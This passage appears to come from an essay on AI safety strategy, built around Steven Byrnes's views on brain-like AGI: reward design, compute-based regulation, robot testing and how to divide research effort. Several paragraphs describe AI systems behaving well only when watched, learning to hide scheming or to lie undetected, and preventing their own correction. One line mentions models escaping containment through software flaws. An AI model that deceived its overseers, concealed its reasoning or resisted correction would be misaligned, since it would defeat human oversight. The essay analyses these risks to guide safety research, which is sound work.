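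Byrnes replies that a clever ruthless agent can behave exactly like a kind one whenever somebody might be watching, so selecting agents by their behaviour can't favour the kind one. Højmark and colleagues make almost the same point about reward-seeking models, which can be impossible to distinguish from well-intentioned ones during training. Their experiment succeeded only because they altered the model's beliefs from outside.

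He is also pessimistic about inspecting a system's internals. He expects that developers would find scheming, and that retraining the system would produce the same result. Training it against the warning signal might only teach it to conceal its thoughts. He seems to dismiss detection too quickly, because a company that knew its system was scheming could decide not to use it, even if it didn't know how to build a better one.

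### Designing the reward

If Byrnes is right, the most important work is to find a reward that would make an AGI care about people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he notes that the reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect. AlphaZero gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and swapping the signs would produce an agent that became extremely good at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on maximising it.

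Choosing a reward is hard because it depends on what somebody can detect. The training program can penalize a lie only when it detects one, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, which could train a system to lie well.

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out how the human reward function leads to compassion and respect for rules. The reward function lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which researchers interested in AI have largely ignored in favour of the cortex. He has some hypotheses from years of work on human social instincts, but says they need much more experimental data, including maps of how the relevant neurons connect. *Reward Function Design*, a companion essay, asks whether the principle behind these instincts could also guide the design of AI rewards. Byrnes also wants AI researchers to look for entirely new kinds of reward, because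 he thinks they view reward functions too narrowly.

In a 2025 paper on learning from experience, Silver and Sutton propose a way to keep an agent's goals adjustable when its rewards come from measurements of the world. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network might set a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's feedback then adjusts the network, so a little human judgement can guide a great deal of learning. Under this scheme, people's concern about an agent making too many paperclips would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources.

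This would have worked for the boat, since OpenAI could change the reward as soon as somebody saw the agent going in circles. Byrnes calls Silver and Sutton's analysis "cursory and flawed", and his example about lying shows one likely problem. An agent rewarded when people seem satisfied has a reason to make them seem satisfied, perhaps by hiding bad news. A capable planner might also foresee a correction and try to prevent it. The proposal is therefore most convincing for agents that people can still understand and interrupt.

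### Rules tied to data centres

If AGI needs enormous computation, governments can conveniently regulate it by the size of training runs. Only a few companies can afford the largest data centres, which are hard to hide and use specialised chips. Governments can require developers to report any training run above a certain size, test the resulting model and protect it from theft. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs.

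| Training run | FLOPs | Compared with the 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² | 1/500 |
| Talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text | 2 × 10²² | 1/500 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | about 1/33 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times |
| Largest run Epoch AI expects by 2030 | 10²⁹ | 10,000 times |

A regulatory threshold low enough to cover Byrnes's AGI would also cover weak models like Talkie, so regulators would have to inspect a huge number of harmless projects to find a dangerous one. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Byrnes therefore thinks governments would benefit only slightly from knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they are running.

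Many safety policies require companies to test a model before releasing it. These might fail too, because Byrnes expects a brain-like system to take over before anyone deploys it. The crucial work before then would be researchers experimenting with small models and publishing their results, and he thinks regulation of this is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs could help people who are trying to replace LLMs, since they can truthfully say that they don't like LLMs either.

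The conclusion depends on his estimate of computation, which is a guess. If early versions of a new method needed 1,000 times as much as he estimates, they would use about as much as GPT-4 and cross the European threshold. Rules for data centres would then apply at first but become less effective as the method became more efficient. That might give governments some warning, provided the rules covered every kind of AI, not only language models.

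Embodied learning would be easier to regulate. A company that needed thousands of robots to train an AGI couldn't easily hide them, and robots that can injure people already raise questions of product safety and liability. Physical tests also take time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one serious failure per million hours, a company needs about three million hours of testing without a serious failure. A thousand robots working around the clock would take 125 days, and a major software update could require repeating the test.

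Liability would give the maker a financial reason to do those tests, though courts would have to divide the blame among the companies that built the robot, trained its model and deployed it. Liability would do less about a system trained in robots and then used for office work, because its mistakes might be harder to trace and machinery safety inspectors would not examine it.

### How to divide the effort

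Byrnes guesses that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. No survey supports the figure, and it describes what people expect more than what they work on. But if it is even roughly right, it raises the question of whether the field should spread its effort across more possible routes to superintelligence.

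Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI will come from LLMs and a 20% chance that it will come from a new method. Suppose also that each doubling of effort on a path brings the same benefit, so returns diminish. The value of the effort is then p × ln(s), where p is the chance that the path leads to AGI and s is its share of workers. One more worker adds value in proportion to p/s:

- LLMs: 0.80/0.95 = 0.84
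- New method: 0.20/0.05 = 4.00

One more person therefore does 4.75 times as much good working on the neglected new method. The advantage shrinks as people move to that method, falling to 2.25 times when it has 10% of the workers and disappearing when it has 20%. The best split gives each path a share of the workers equal to its probability.

That result depends on some generous assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

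| Changed assumption | Value of one more worker on the new method, relative to LLMs |
|---|---|
| None | 4.75 |
| Value grows with the square root of effort | 1.1 |
| A tenth of LLM safety work also helps with the new method | 1.4 |
| A fifth of LLM safety work also helps with the new method | 0.8 |
| Doubling the effort brings only a quarter as much benefit | 1.2 |
| Half the benefit would still be available to people who started later | 2.4 |
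| Speeding up the new method cancels 80% of the benefit | 0.95 |

If a fifth of LLM safety work also applies to the neglected path, that path already has nearly five times as much safety work as it seems to, and the next person should work on LLM safety. Byrnes would put that fraction much lower, because he thinks aligning a brain-like AGI is a different and much harder problem.

Safety work for a new algorithm is probably less tractable than safety work for LLMs, because researchers can run experiments on LLMs now but can't test a reward on an algorithm that doesn't exist. They can still study animals' brains and today's reinforcement learning agents, so the work isn't pure speculation.

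It is harder to judge which safety work is more urgent. If LLMs might reach AGI within two or three years, safety work on them is urgent, and if it succeeds, people may have time and AI help to make the next method safe. But Byrnes expects at most two years between a new method's first impressive results and superintelligence. If he is right, people who wait for those results before working on the method's safety will start too late.

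Unlike the other risks, the risk of speeding up the new method can make safety work harmful as well as less useful. Anyone who discovered how the cortex learns would have done much of the work of building the AGI that Byrnes fears. Studying the brain's reward signals seems safer, because they help determine a system's goals, and understanding them wouldn't reveal how the system learns so well. Researchers on this path should probably judge each project separately and think carefully before publishing.

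With odds of 80 to 20, these adjustments support moving some people to the neglected path, perhaps enough to double its share, but not most of the field. Someone as confident as Byrnes that LLMs will fall short should favor moving many more.

### Work that serves every pathway

Some safety work is useful wherever AGI comes from:

- **Containment.** Any powerful system in training needs tight limits on what it can reach. OpenAI's models escaped through ordinary software flaws, and a brain-like system could use the same ones.
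- **Better rewards and graders.** LLM developers need rewards that are hard to game just as much as Silver or Byrnes would, and one reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that LLM research has no real field of reward design either.
- **Tests that don't rely on a system's own account.** AISI's reviewers examine what models did, which works even if a system writes no reasoning.
- **Tools for looking inside networks.** Particular findings about transformers may not carry over to a new design, but methods such as training a probe and then altering the activity it reads should work on many kinds of network.
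- **Stronger defences.** Secure software and protection against pandemics would help against a rogue AI of any kind, as well as against people who misuse one.
- **Reporting incidents and stopping.** A developer needs to notice trouble, tell others and be able to halt training quickly, whatever algorithm is running.

In the example with odds of 80 to 20, a worker whose efforts counted fully on both paths would add 0.84 + 4.00 = 4.84, more than a specialist on either. Shared work is rarely that efficient, because a general tool usually fits each system less well than one built for it. If it were half as effective on each path, it would add 2.42, nearly three times as much as another LLM specialist but much less than another specialist on the new method.
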